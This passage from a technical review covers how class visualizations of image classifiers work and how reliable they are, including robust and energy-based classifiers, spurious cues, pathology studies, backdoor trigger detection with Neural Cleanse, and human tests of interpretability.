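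Bojan and colleagues also trained their guidance classifier adversarially. They cite Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to ordinary gradients and argue that adversarial training constrains the gradients because it uses them to compute the error. This constrains the gradients of the probabilities but not those of the logits, because adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even on altered photographs. Subtracting the average logit therefore makes as much sense for a robust classifier as for an ordinary one.

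### Robust CLIP

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, extended the idea to CLIP, where a sentence takes the place of a class. One of their methods fine-tunes CLIP's image network f on ImageNet photographs without using the labels. It minimizes the average of

max over δ of ‖f_original(x) − f(x + δ)‖²

with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 4/255. The new network thus learns to give an altered photograph nearly the same output as the original network gave the unaltered one. Because the outputs stay close to the original ones, CLIP's text vectors still work with the new network.

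Croce and colleagues then started from a plain gray image and searched for one whose output matched that of a given photograph. The search produced only noise with ordinary CLIP, but with robust CLIP it produced an image with recognizably the same content as the photograph. Searches for images that match a sentence also worked, and some of the results showed famous people and paintings that CLIP had memorized.

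The robust versions were also better at judging which of two images is more like a third. On one test of this, a CLIP model agreed with people 85.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 91.1% afterwards. Under a small adversarial change, agreement fell to 0.0% for the original model and 71.8% for the robust one.

### The logit as the log-probability of an image

Every softmax classifier contains an implicit model of images, as Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, but ordinary training does not make it realistic. In 2020, Will Grathwohl and colleagues proposed training that model along with the classifier, under the name joint energy-based model, or JEM. The starting point is to define the probability of an image x together with a class c as

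p(x, c) = exp(z_c(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(z_c(x)) over all classes and all possible images. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x, c) = z_c(x) − log Z

so the logit is the log-probability of the image and the class together, up to a constant. Summing over the classes gives the probability of the image alone:

log p(x) = S(x) − log Z, where S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

Dividing p(x, c) by p(x) gives the usual softmax probability p(c|x). The word "energy" comes from physics, where lower-energy states are more probable. Here the energy is −z_c(x). Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for every image, so a search over images can be done without it.

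Without joint training, the formula can be badly wrong. In the toy network from the second section, the photograph with activations (2, 1, 0) has S = 3.49. Tripling the activations raises S to 9.20, so the formula makes the new input about 300 times as probable, even though there may be no real cat with that much fur.

If the model of images is accurate, the logit becomes a much better objective for a search. Its gradient is

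∇z_c(x) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(c|x)

Up to a constant, the logit for class c is the sum from Bayes' rule in the last section, log p(x) + log p(c|x), but one network now supplies both terms. Raising the logit makes the image more like a real image and more typical of class c. Raising log p(c|x) alone leaves out log p(x), the term that favors realistic images.

#### Training both parts

The training objective is the average of log p(c|x) + log p(x) over the training photographs. The first term is the usual cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The gradient of the second with respect to the weights is

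∇_θ log p(x) = ∇_θ S(x) − average of ∇_θ S(x′) over images x′ drawn from the model

Training therefore raises S for real photographs and lowers it for images to which the model assigns high probability. It finds those images by following the gradient of S with respect to the pixels, adding a little noise at every step. The training loop thus includes a search for high-scoring images, and if the search finds a fooling image, the next update lowers that image's S.

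Grathwohl and colleagues reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this method, and their images had an FID of 38.4. Knopov (2026) repeated the experiment in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* and got 92.88% accuracy and an FID of 44.46. But all four of Knopov's training runs collapsed after more than 110 passes through the data. In the two runs with complete records, it took no more than one pass for S for the model's own images to fall from about 0.3 to about −38 and for test accuracy to drop to between 12% and 24%. Grathwohl and colleagues had already described this instability and had not found a way to prevent it.

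### Adversarially trained successors

Later versions, mostly still on CIFAR-10, improved the images or the training. Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, smoothed the energy function and stopped using randomly altered photographs in the image-modeling part. This lowered the FID to 9.41, with 95.5% accuracy. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) added adversarial training to the classification part, but reported an FID of 41.17, no better than the original model's.

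*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) used the energy formulation to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images. The adversarial examples made during training play the same role as the images sampled from the model in joint training.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the energies of photographs, adversarial examples and generated images in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Attacks changed a photograph's energy by 10.18 on average in an ordinary classifier, 5.93 in a JEM and 1.46 in an adversarially trained classifier, but JEMs gave generated images energies closer to those of photographs. The paper therefore adds a training term that looks for the small change that most raises a photograph's energy, and trains the network to reduce that increase. The resulting classifier was 68.76%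 accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, almost 11 points higher than the best earlier adversarial training, and 32.40% accurate under attack on a subset of ImageNet.

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented the first joint energy-based classifier to work on full ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. The method starts from a classifier already trained adversarially and adds a second task. A search takes photographs that belong to none of the ImageNet classes and changes them to raise S. The network then learns to distinguish the results from real ImageNet photographs, using 1 / (1 + exp(−S)) as the probability that an image is real. A searched image whose S is already very low has almost no further effect on the weights, which prevents the runaway changes seen in Knopov's runs.

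| Network | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| ResNet-50 | Joint | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | Adversarial only | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | Joint | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | Adversarial only | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | Joint | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

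The classifiers' best FID, 3.29, was better than those of some well-known diffusion models, including one with 3.60, but the best generator in the comparison reached 1.73. Longer searches during training gave better images but less accurate classifiers. For ResNet-50, doubling the search steps from 15 to 30 improved the FID to 5.28 and cut accuracy to 55.96%.

The attacks in the table limit the norm of the change, which put the first ConvNeXt at a disadvantage because it had trained against changes limited per pixel. Its FID of 44.46 was measured with zero search steps, which suggests that it is the FID of the unaltered starting photographs. Image generation with the joint model also starts from such photographs, so some of the realistic detail is present before the search begins. Yin and colleagues found that training also works from random noise, with reasonable but weaker images.

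The drawback of this stability is that the network learns which images are realistic, but not how common each one is. Yin and colleagues prove that, at the ideal solution, S is 0 for every real photograph and each logit equals log p(c|x). All photographs that are certainly cats would then have a cat logit of 0, the highest value possible on real photographs. The classifier would have no single most cat-like photograph, and the one a search reaches would depend on where it starts.

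### Between classifying and modeling images

Joint training also lets researchers vary how much a network learns about images and how much about labels. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of the same network, varying a coefficient α from 0 (labels only) to 1 (images only). They rescaled the two parts of the training objective to have comparable effects on the weights, and compared the networks with people on six kinds of test.

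| Test | Best α |
|---|---|
| Which parts of an image matter for recognizing the object | about 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which of two distorted images is closer to the original | 0.6 |
| How people's answers split on ambiguous images | 0.8 |

The best values of α were also around 0.5 to 0.6 on the other two tests, which used distorted photographs and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Neither end of the range was best on any test. But on the shape and texture test, the share of decisions based on shape kept rising with α, to nearly 0.7, compared with about 0.96 for people. A network trained only on images fails that test, as expected, because it has never learned to name classes.

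Chang Ortega and colleagues also ran a noisy search for a higher S, starting from the images with conflicting shape and texture. With α = 0 the search hardly changed the network's preference, but with α of 0.3 or more it moved the images toward the shape and weakened the texture. So the balance between the two training objectives can change what a search draws even when the architecture and data stay the same. However, the ImageNet versions worked on the compressed output of another network instead of on pixels, and the explanation for why the best α differs between tests is untested.

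### Applying the results to ordinary classifiers

If the search produces a recognizable cat for a robust classifier, that classifier's score depends on visible features of cats. An ordinary classifier's score may depend on different features, because adversarial training is meant to discourage the faint patterns that ordinary classifiers use. For example, Robust CLIP's training keeps its outputs on photographs close to those of ordinary CLIP, yet the same search produces recognizable content with Robust CLIP and noise with ordinary CLIP.

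Milder adversarial training narrows the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues limited the norm of each change to a training image to 0.05, compared with the common limit of 3.0. They report that the resulting network is about as accurate as an ordinary one but gives more structured gradients, while a strongly robust classifier tends to neglect fine edges and details. The mildly trained network may still use different features from an ordinary one, and their searches also used smoothness penalties and the activation statistics of a source photograph.

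To test whether an ordinary classifier responds to a robust classifier's image, one can run the image through it and record the class logit. A high logit means that the drawn features are sufficient for a high score in both networks. But a search on the ordinary network may find a noisy image with a much higher logit. In that case, the robust classifier's image would be one of many inputs that drive the score, and not the strongest.

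Robust classifiers do not necessarily share people's categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust ImageNet classifiers and searched BigGAN's inputs for images on which two of them disagreed, with one giving a high probability to "lion", for example, and the other to "golden retriever". They made 1,008 such images from eight classes, and 60 people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. The four classifiers matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people who judged the image matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

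The four classifiers' average agreement with people has to be close to 50%, because every answer matches exactly one of the two classifiers that disagree. The experiment also found that no classifier did much better than the others. In a simulation where people's answers followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often.

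Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a classifier's outputs only near photographs and leaves the class boundaries elsewhere almost unconstrained. A class visualization can also lie far from any photograph, so a robust classifier's high "lion" score does not guarantee that people would see a lion. However, their images came from a generator driven by two classifiers at once, and all four classifiers had been trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. Nobody has yet run the same test on images that a search produced for one class alone.

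## What class visualizations have shown about learned concepts

The best-known finding from a class visualization comes from *Inceptionism*, a 2015 post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka. They made images for several classes by starting from random noise and requiring neighboring pixels to be correlated. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells together with a weightlifter's muscular arm. Mordvintsev and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had not separated the object from its usual surroundings, and guessed that it might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm.

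The arms in the dumbbell image must have come from the classifier, because the smoothness constraint contains no information about arms. But not every training photograph of a dumbbell need have shown an arm. Suppose arms appear in 60% of the dumbbell photographs and in 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, an arm multiplies the odds of "dumbbell" by 12, which adds log 12, or about 2.5, to its log-odds against the other classes. A search would produce arms even though 40% of the dumbbell photographs had none. The image therefore suggests only that arms were more common in photographs of dumbbells than in other photographs.

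Mordvintsev and colleagues did not count the arms in the training photographs or check whether the classifier would label an arm alone as a dumbbell. Later work on other classes has added such checks.

### Several appearances of one class

ImageNet's "grocery store" photographs include rows of fruit, a cashier at work and a storefront seen from the parking lot. A single image cannot show all of these realistically, but mixing them can raise the class score because the last layer adds their contributions. Suppose one penultimate activation responds to storefronts and another to produce, and both have a weight of 2 for "grocery store". A photograph of a storefront with activations (3, 0) and one of produce with (0, 3) both score 6. An image with activations (3, 3) scores 12, so the search for the highest-scoring image moves toward a jumble of storefront and produce that hardly any photograph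 resembles.

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* that if two photographs have the same top class, any weighted average of their penultimate activations has that top class too, because each logit of the average is the same weighted average of the two photographs' logits. Classification therefore doesn't require the network to separate the different appearances of a class.

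#### Clustering the activations

Wei and colleagues grouped a class's photographs by their penultimate-layer activations. They then ran one search per group, computing the class score from only the activations that were above zero for that group. For "orange" and "pool table", the searches produced clearly different versions of the object. The groups for other classes differed in scale, viewing angle, color or content.

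One study restricted the search to parts of the image by letting the class score depend on only some of the 6 × 6 positions in the network's last convolutional layer at a time. For "terrier", every position gave a dog's head. For "monastery", the top of the image gave domes, the middle gave windows and the bottom gave doors, so the network had learned something about where the parts of a monastery usually are.

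As a check, Wei and colleagues showed each generated image beside photographs from its group, and they looked alike. This is weak confirmation, because those photographs had defined the group. The search also pulled small patches of the image toward patches of real photographs from the same class, so some of the natural color came from those photographs rather than the network.

#### Different starting images

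Searches that start from random images tend to end at the same picture, as Erhan and colleagues found. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* therefore starts from averages of real photographs:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and record the 4,096 penultimate activations for each.
2. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, so that those with similar activations lie close together.
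3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
5. Start one search from each of the ten averages.

Class visualizations for "bell pepper" showed a single red pepper on a white background, several yellow ones, and green ones on the plant or on a cutting board. Those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats in front of a stage, and the building's facade by day and by night. The "bow tie" images included cats wearing bow ties.

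The starting averages are blurry, but they contain the main colors and layout of their cluster. If an average is green in the middle and brown at the edges, the green pepper on a cutting board in the resulting visualization comes partly from the photographs and partly from the network. The photographs contribute less to the fine detail, since averaging 15 of them removes most of it.

The network was more confident that some visualizations of the "grocery store" class showed "custard apple" or "fig" than "grocery store". This happened because many training photographs labeled "grocery store" show little except rows of apples or artichokes, and the network gives both the store and produce labels a high probability for those photographs too. The visualizations revealed a real overlap between the classes.

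#### A term that rewards diversity

*Feature Visualization* instead optimizes several images at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For each image, it computes a table G from the activations in one layer:

G_ij = Σ a_i a_j

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of channels i and j at the same position, and the sum runs over all positions. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between two images' tables, summed over all pairs of images.

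Suppose a layer has one channel for red skin, one for green skin, and only two positions. An image with red activations of 2 and 1 and no green has G_red,red = 2² + 1² = 5 and zeros elsewhere in the table. Swapping the two positions gives the same table, so the similarity is 1 and moving the red skin around does not help the search. An image with green activations of 2 and 1 and no red has a 5 in a different cell. Its similarity to the red image is 0, so the term favors a pair with one red image and one green image.

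This method needs no photographs of the class, but making the generated images differ from one another can introduce things the network does not respond to. *Feature Visualization* reports that unrelated details such as eyes sometimes appeared. For a unit that responds to balls, the images showed various balls but did not clearly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. According to the paper, clustering splits a unit's responses more naturally but may be less useful for predicting what the network does with other kinds of data. The paper's examples are units inside the network, which the researchers checked against photographs that activated them.

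#### Maps of activations

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) replaces the single image with a map. Its researchers took one position from each of a million ImageNet photographs, recorded the activations there and arranged them in two dimensions by similarity. They then divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell and searched for an image that matched each average. To connect the map to a class, they estimated how much the activations h at a position contribute to the class logit as

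h·∇z_c

where the gradient is taken with respect to h. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the cells that contributed most to "fireboat" showed windows, crane-like structures and water. The cell with windows contributed even more to "streetcar", which suggests that the water and the crane do much of the work of telling the two apart. Photographs of the two classes fit this, since fireboats usually have water behind them and streetcars have buildings.

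Researchers can also use such a map to find possible mistakes to test. In one example, adding a picture of a baseball to the input can switch the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

### Accidental cues

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for accidental cues, which raise a class score without being part of the object. They focused on harmful cues, which make the classifier give the label even when the object is missing.

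#### Splitting the logit

Apart from the bias, a class logit is the sum of the products u_j of each class weight and its penultimate activation. Single activations often respond to several things, so Neuhaus and colleagues regrouped these products. They applied principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions v₁, v₂, … along which a set of data varies most, to the products from all the training photographs of a class. The contribution of direction l to the logit of a photograph is

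α_l = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((u − ū)·v_l)

where ū is the average of u over the class. The logit is then the sum of all the α_l plus a constant that is the same for every photograph.

Suppose the "hummingbird" logit depends on two penultimate activations, one for birds (weight 2) and one for feeders (weight 1), and the average hummingbird photograph has activations of 3 and 1. Leaving out the bias, its logit is 6 + 1 = 7. A photograph of a feeder with no bird has activations of 0 and 5. Relative to the average, its bird contribution is 0 − 6 = −6 and its feeder contribution is 5 − 1 = 4, so the feeder offsets most of the loss from the missing bird and the logit is 7 − 6 + 4 = 5.

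Neuhaus and colleagues looked for accidental cues in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which has 2,048 penultimate activations. For each class, they took the 128 directions along which these activations varied most. For each direction, they started from a plain gray image and searched for a change of limited size that raised α_l. They kept the ten directions whose images got the highest probability for the class. A researcher then examined each image, the five training photographs with the highest α_l, and heatmaps of the parts that mattered. A direction counted as an accidental cue only if the image mainly showed something other than the object, all the photographs contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly missed the object.

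Each class took about 45 seconds, or 13 hours in all. A second person then checked the results, leaving 322 cues in 233 classes. With this method, a person has to recognize the cue in the image, whereas DEXTER and LINE name it in words.

#### Confirmation on photographs

For "hummingbird", one of the images showed a feeder and no bird. Feeders are visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and another 15% show part of one. To test whether a feeder alone was enough to produce the label, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million photographs of the OpenImages collection by α_l. Of the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the robust network classified as "hummingbird", 77 contained no hummingbird but were also classified as "hummingbird" by three ordinary classifiers. Many of the 77 showed red flowers. Some classes had more such photographs, including "freight car", which had 179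 and whose cue was graffiti.

Photographs of feeders from Flickr gave the same result. Two of the photographs showed bees on a feeder, but all four classifiers labeled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The classifiers similarly used plants as a cue for "koala" and jets of water as a cue for "fireboat", so they labeled many photographs of fountains as fireboats.

These photographs show that the mistake happens but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being misclassified. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten photographs of the cue alone for each of three classes, without using a classifier to choose them. They also tested a correction that removes a cue's contribution to the logit whenever that contribution is positive. In the toy example, this lowers the logit of the empty feeder from 5 to 1.

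| Class | Photographs of the cue alone | Given the class label | Given it after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeders | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Gondola | Buildings and canals | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Flagpole | US flags | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The test used a small sample of ten photographs per class, and only the robust network. Still, the correction is stronger evidence than the labels alone, because it changes only the part of the logit that the visualization had identified, and the mistakes became less common.

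Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Every photograph showed the cue without the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had mislabeled it. They measured how often a classifier gives a real photograph of the class a higher class probability than a photograph of the cue. A classifier that ignores the cue would score 1. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630 on average. An ordinary ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803, or 0.910 when pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, which has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders. The correction raised the robust network's score to 0.763 and reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.6 percentage points.

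The cues found in a robust classifier thus also affect ordinary ones, which suggests that they come mainly from the training photographs. "Puck" is an extreme case. The puck is often too small to see or outside the cropped picture, and all 75 photographs of ice hockey without a puck were still classified as "puck". "Dumbbell" is also one of the 100 classes, so classifiers rely on an accidental cue for it, although these are different networks from the one whose 2015 visualizations showed arms.

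### Tissue and cancer under the microscope

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (March 2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues asked four pathologists to label class visualizations from a classifier of stained tissue samples. Pathologists can judge whether a visualization of "smooth muscle" looks right, which few other people can do.

Gustav and colleagues built the classifier by adding one linear layer to UNI, a 24-layer vision transformer already trained on pathology images, and training only that layer. One version learned nine kinds of tissue, among them fat, mucus, smooth muscle and tumor, from 100,000 image patches taken from 86 colorectal cancer slides, and reached 92% accuracy. Another learned eleven types of cancer from a much larger collection and reached 86%.

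The visualizations for each class started from random images and were optimized for 8,192 steps to maximize the class logit, with the search done in Fourier space to reduce fine noise. Raw logits reportedly gave the most coherent images. Pathologists independently labeled the visualizations and a set of real patches, choosing one class for each image or marking it as uncertain.

#### Measuring agreement

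Gustav and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of pairs of pathologists who gave an image the same label, averaged over all images. Four pathologists form six pairs, so if three answer "muscle" and one answers "stroma" (connective tissue), three of the six pairs agree and the image contributes 0.5. P_e is the share of pairs that would agree if everyone picked labels at random with the same overall frequencies. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

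On the tissue classes, κ was 0.75 for real patches and 0.31 for class visualizations. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, the agreement expected by chance, P_e, would be 1/9, and these values would mean that about 78% of pairs of pathologists agreed on a real patch and 39% on a visualization.

#### What the pathologists recognized

The pathologists consistently identified fat, lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell), normal colon lining and tumor. The images for these classes contained the patterns that pathologists look for, such as large empty bubbles for fat and dense clusters of small, dark nuclei for lymphocytes. This confirmed that the network's scores for these classes respond to recognizable features. The pathologists often disagreed about stroma and muscle, which both stain pink and contain long, thin cells.

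The visualizations of cancer types were much harder to label. Those for colon, rectal, lung and prostate adenocarcinoma all had similar gland-like structures, and colon and rectal cancer were particularly hard to tell apart. The pathologists also mistook breast cancer for kidney cancer and lymphoma for sarcoma. Treating all the adenocarcinomas as one class improved agreement, but it stayed well below the level for real patches.

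Gustav and colleagues attribute much of this to biology, since pathologists also agreed less on real patches of cancer types than on real patches of tissue. But biology cannot explain the whole drop, because the pathologists agreed on the same nine tissue classes far more often when they saw real patches than when they saw visualizations. The classifier also told the eleven cancers apart with 86% accuracy, so it must use differences that the pathologists did not see in the visualizations.

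The researchers made a second set of images by matching averages of activations from real patches, as in the activation atlases above. For tissue, κ was 0.58 on these images, almost twice the value for the class visualizations. Unlike the class visualizations, these images were made from a middle layer and from activations produced by real tissue, and either difference could explain the gain.

κ measures whether pathologists agree with one another, and four people can agree on the wrong class. Gustav and colleagues therefore also compared the labels with the class that each image was meant to show. Accuracy was moderate to high for tissue and uniformly low for individual cancer types. They used one trained network for each task and have yet to test how much the results depend on the starting image and the search settings.

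### Searching for planted triggers

Someone who controls part of a classifier's training data can plant a trigger by stamping a small pattern, such as a white square, on some of the training images and changing their labels to a class of their choice. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns any image with the pattern to the chosen class. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, adapted the search for a class's strongest input to find such triggers.

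Their search looks for one patch that works on every image. A pattern Δ holds the patch's colors, and a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, determines how much the patch covers. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

The search changes m and Δ to minimize, over many clean images x,

L(c, x′) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

where L is the cross-entropy with class c as the label. The first term makes the classifier answer c, and the second keeps the patch small. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch moved more than 99% of the images into class c.

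Wang and colleagues repeated the search for every class and compared the sizes of the patches. An ordinary class needs a large patch to override whatever else is in the picture, whereas a class with a planted trigger needs only a small one. To find unusually small patches, they scored each patch by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. Suppose seven classes need patches of 110, 105, 100, 100, 95, 90 and 20 pixels. The median size is 100 and the median distance is 5, so the smallest patch scores 80 / 7.4, or about 10.8, and the next smallest scores 1.3. They treated a class as infected if its patch was small and scored above 2.

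#### Detection results

The tests covered six infected networks, which recognized handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had values above 3, and their clean versions stayed below 2. In four of the six, the method flagged only the infected class. In the other two, it also flagged uninfected classes, 23 in a network that recognized 1,283 faces and one in another face network.

Wang and colleagues knew the triggers, so they could compare them with the patches they had recovered. In the four networks with a planted white square, the recovered patch was in the same place and looked similar, although it was usually a little smaller and had some colored pixels. In the other two networks, which had larger triggers, the recovered patch was in a different place and less than a sixth of the trigger's size. The search had found the smallest pattern that used the same weakness, rather than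 the trigger the attacker had planted.

In the strongest check of the recovered patches, Wang and colleagues used them to remove the backdoors. They stamped each network's patch on some training images, kept the correct labels and trained the network for one more pass. The attackers' original triggers worked on at least 97% of images before this training and at most 6.7% afterward, so even an imprecise reconstruction was good enough to repair the network.

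#### Where detection fails

The size test depends on the trigger being small. For traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, it failed once the planted square was larger than 14 × 14. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had triggers, because small patches were then no longer unusual. In that case, the search still recovered patterns that looked like the planted ones.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that methods that search for one backdoor trigger per class assume the trigger works on images of any class. An attacker can plant a trigger that works only on images of stop signs, for example. Finding it takes a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, which means 1,806 searches instead of 43 for a network with 43 classes. Searching once per class already took 5.2 hours for a face-recognition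 network with 1,283 classes.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a search for a fixed pattern misses triggers that are not patches, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

The search can also raise false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that it sometimes finds a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody has tampered with. On CIFAR-10, the patch for "airplane" looked like a real airplane. A picture of an airplane is good evidence for that class, so the search had produced a small class visualization.

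## Tests of whether class visualizations explain the network

The bird feeder in the "hummingbird" image suggested a mistake that Neuhaus and colleagues then found the network making on photographs. Few class visualizations have been checked this way, so most of the evidence about their reliability comes from tests of the search method in general. Some tests measure whether the images help people predict a network's responses, and others compare how a network processes the images and photographs. There is also a mathematical argument about how much the highest point of a function can reveal about the function.

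### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict GoogLeNet's activations. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs and had to pick the one that activated a given channel more. One was among the 20 of 50,000 validation photographs that activated the channel least, and the other was among the 110 that activated it most.

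To learn what the channel responds to, the participant could study reference images at the sides of the screen, nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones. In some trials these were synthetic images found by a search using the 2017 recipe. In others they were photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. Some trials had no reference images.

The first experiment tested ten people who knew such networks well on 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average and were more often very confident. The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them new to the subject, and the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs.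 The experts did no better than the newcomers. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked channels with clear synthetic images or chose them at random, so the selection of attractive examples for publication is not the main problem.

Photographs have an advantage here because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable for anyone who uses the network on ordinary photographs, but it leaves open whether synthetic images are more helpful for predicting its behavior on unusual inputs.

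The synthetic images also activated the channels beyond the range that photographs reach, almost always about ten times as strongly. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search early, at the activation level of the strongest photographs, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

### Covering part of a photograph

Searching for the input that most strongly activates a channel is supposed to separate the features that cause the response from those that merely accompany them. People can often pick the photograph that activates the channel more strongly without making that distinction. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, someone who believes it responds to whole dogs will still usually choose correctly.

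In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how a change to an image would affect a channel's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. They were online workers in groups of 50, and each group saw one kind of reference image.

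| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other forms | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The other forms of reference image were a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the rest. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, so careless answers don't explain the small differences between the groups.

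Some simple rules did almost as well without any knowledge of the channel. Always choosing the copy with the main object less covered gave 63% accuracy, and so did choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. The reference images improved on these rules by at most about 4 percentage points.

A square of fixed size is imprecise because it can hide several features at once. The task was also easier when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more. Even so, if synthetic images isolated causes better than photographs do, they should have shown an advantage in this task.

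### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Researchers had tuned the search mainly on GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, including ConvNeXt, vision transformers, CLIP-trained networks and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They chose about 84 units at random from each network and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

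With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time on every network, and photographs helped more than synthetic images in every comparison. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were harder to understand than GoogLeNet, despite their higher accuracy. Synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from the ordinary one, which fits with the clearer images that searches on robust classifiers produce. But photographs helped far more, even for the robust network.

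Zimmermann and colleagues then made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP, by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. The distribution of activations had a single smooth peak, with no separate group of photographs at the top, so the less extreme photographs probably didn't represent a different kind of response. People had learned what the strongest activations look like but little about how the unit responds to other photographs.

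All three studies tested units inside networks, not class logits. For a class, the two-photograph task would be trivial, since anyone can guess that a photograph of a cat gets a higher "cat" score than one of a bus. It is more useful to know which of two cats scores higher, or what else gets the label. The experiment with MACO images did use class scores and found that the images helped, but it had no group that saw photographs. Pathologists agreed much more about real tissue than about class visualizations. There is therefore less direct evidence on class logits than on internal units, and it does not show that visualizations do better than photographs.

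### Comparing activations layer by layer

People might fail to understand an image that accurately represents the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested, without human judges, whether the network processes a class visualization like a photograph of the class. If a "cat" visualization shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do, and not only in the last layer.

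They used the last layer of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, because each unit there has a known class. The test works as follows:

1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten visualizations of each with the 2017 recipe.
2. Run the visualizations and validation photographs through the network, and record the activations in each of its 138 layers and sublayers. Leave out photographs that the network misclassifies.
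3. In each layer, measure how similar the activations are for a pair of images. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each image's activations from lowest to highest and then correlates the two sets of ranks.
4. Average over three kinds of pairs, which are two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a visualization with a photograph of its own class.

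The measure uses ranks, so multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change it. It therefore doesn't penalize a visualization just for producing stronger activations than a photograph.

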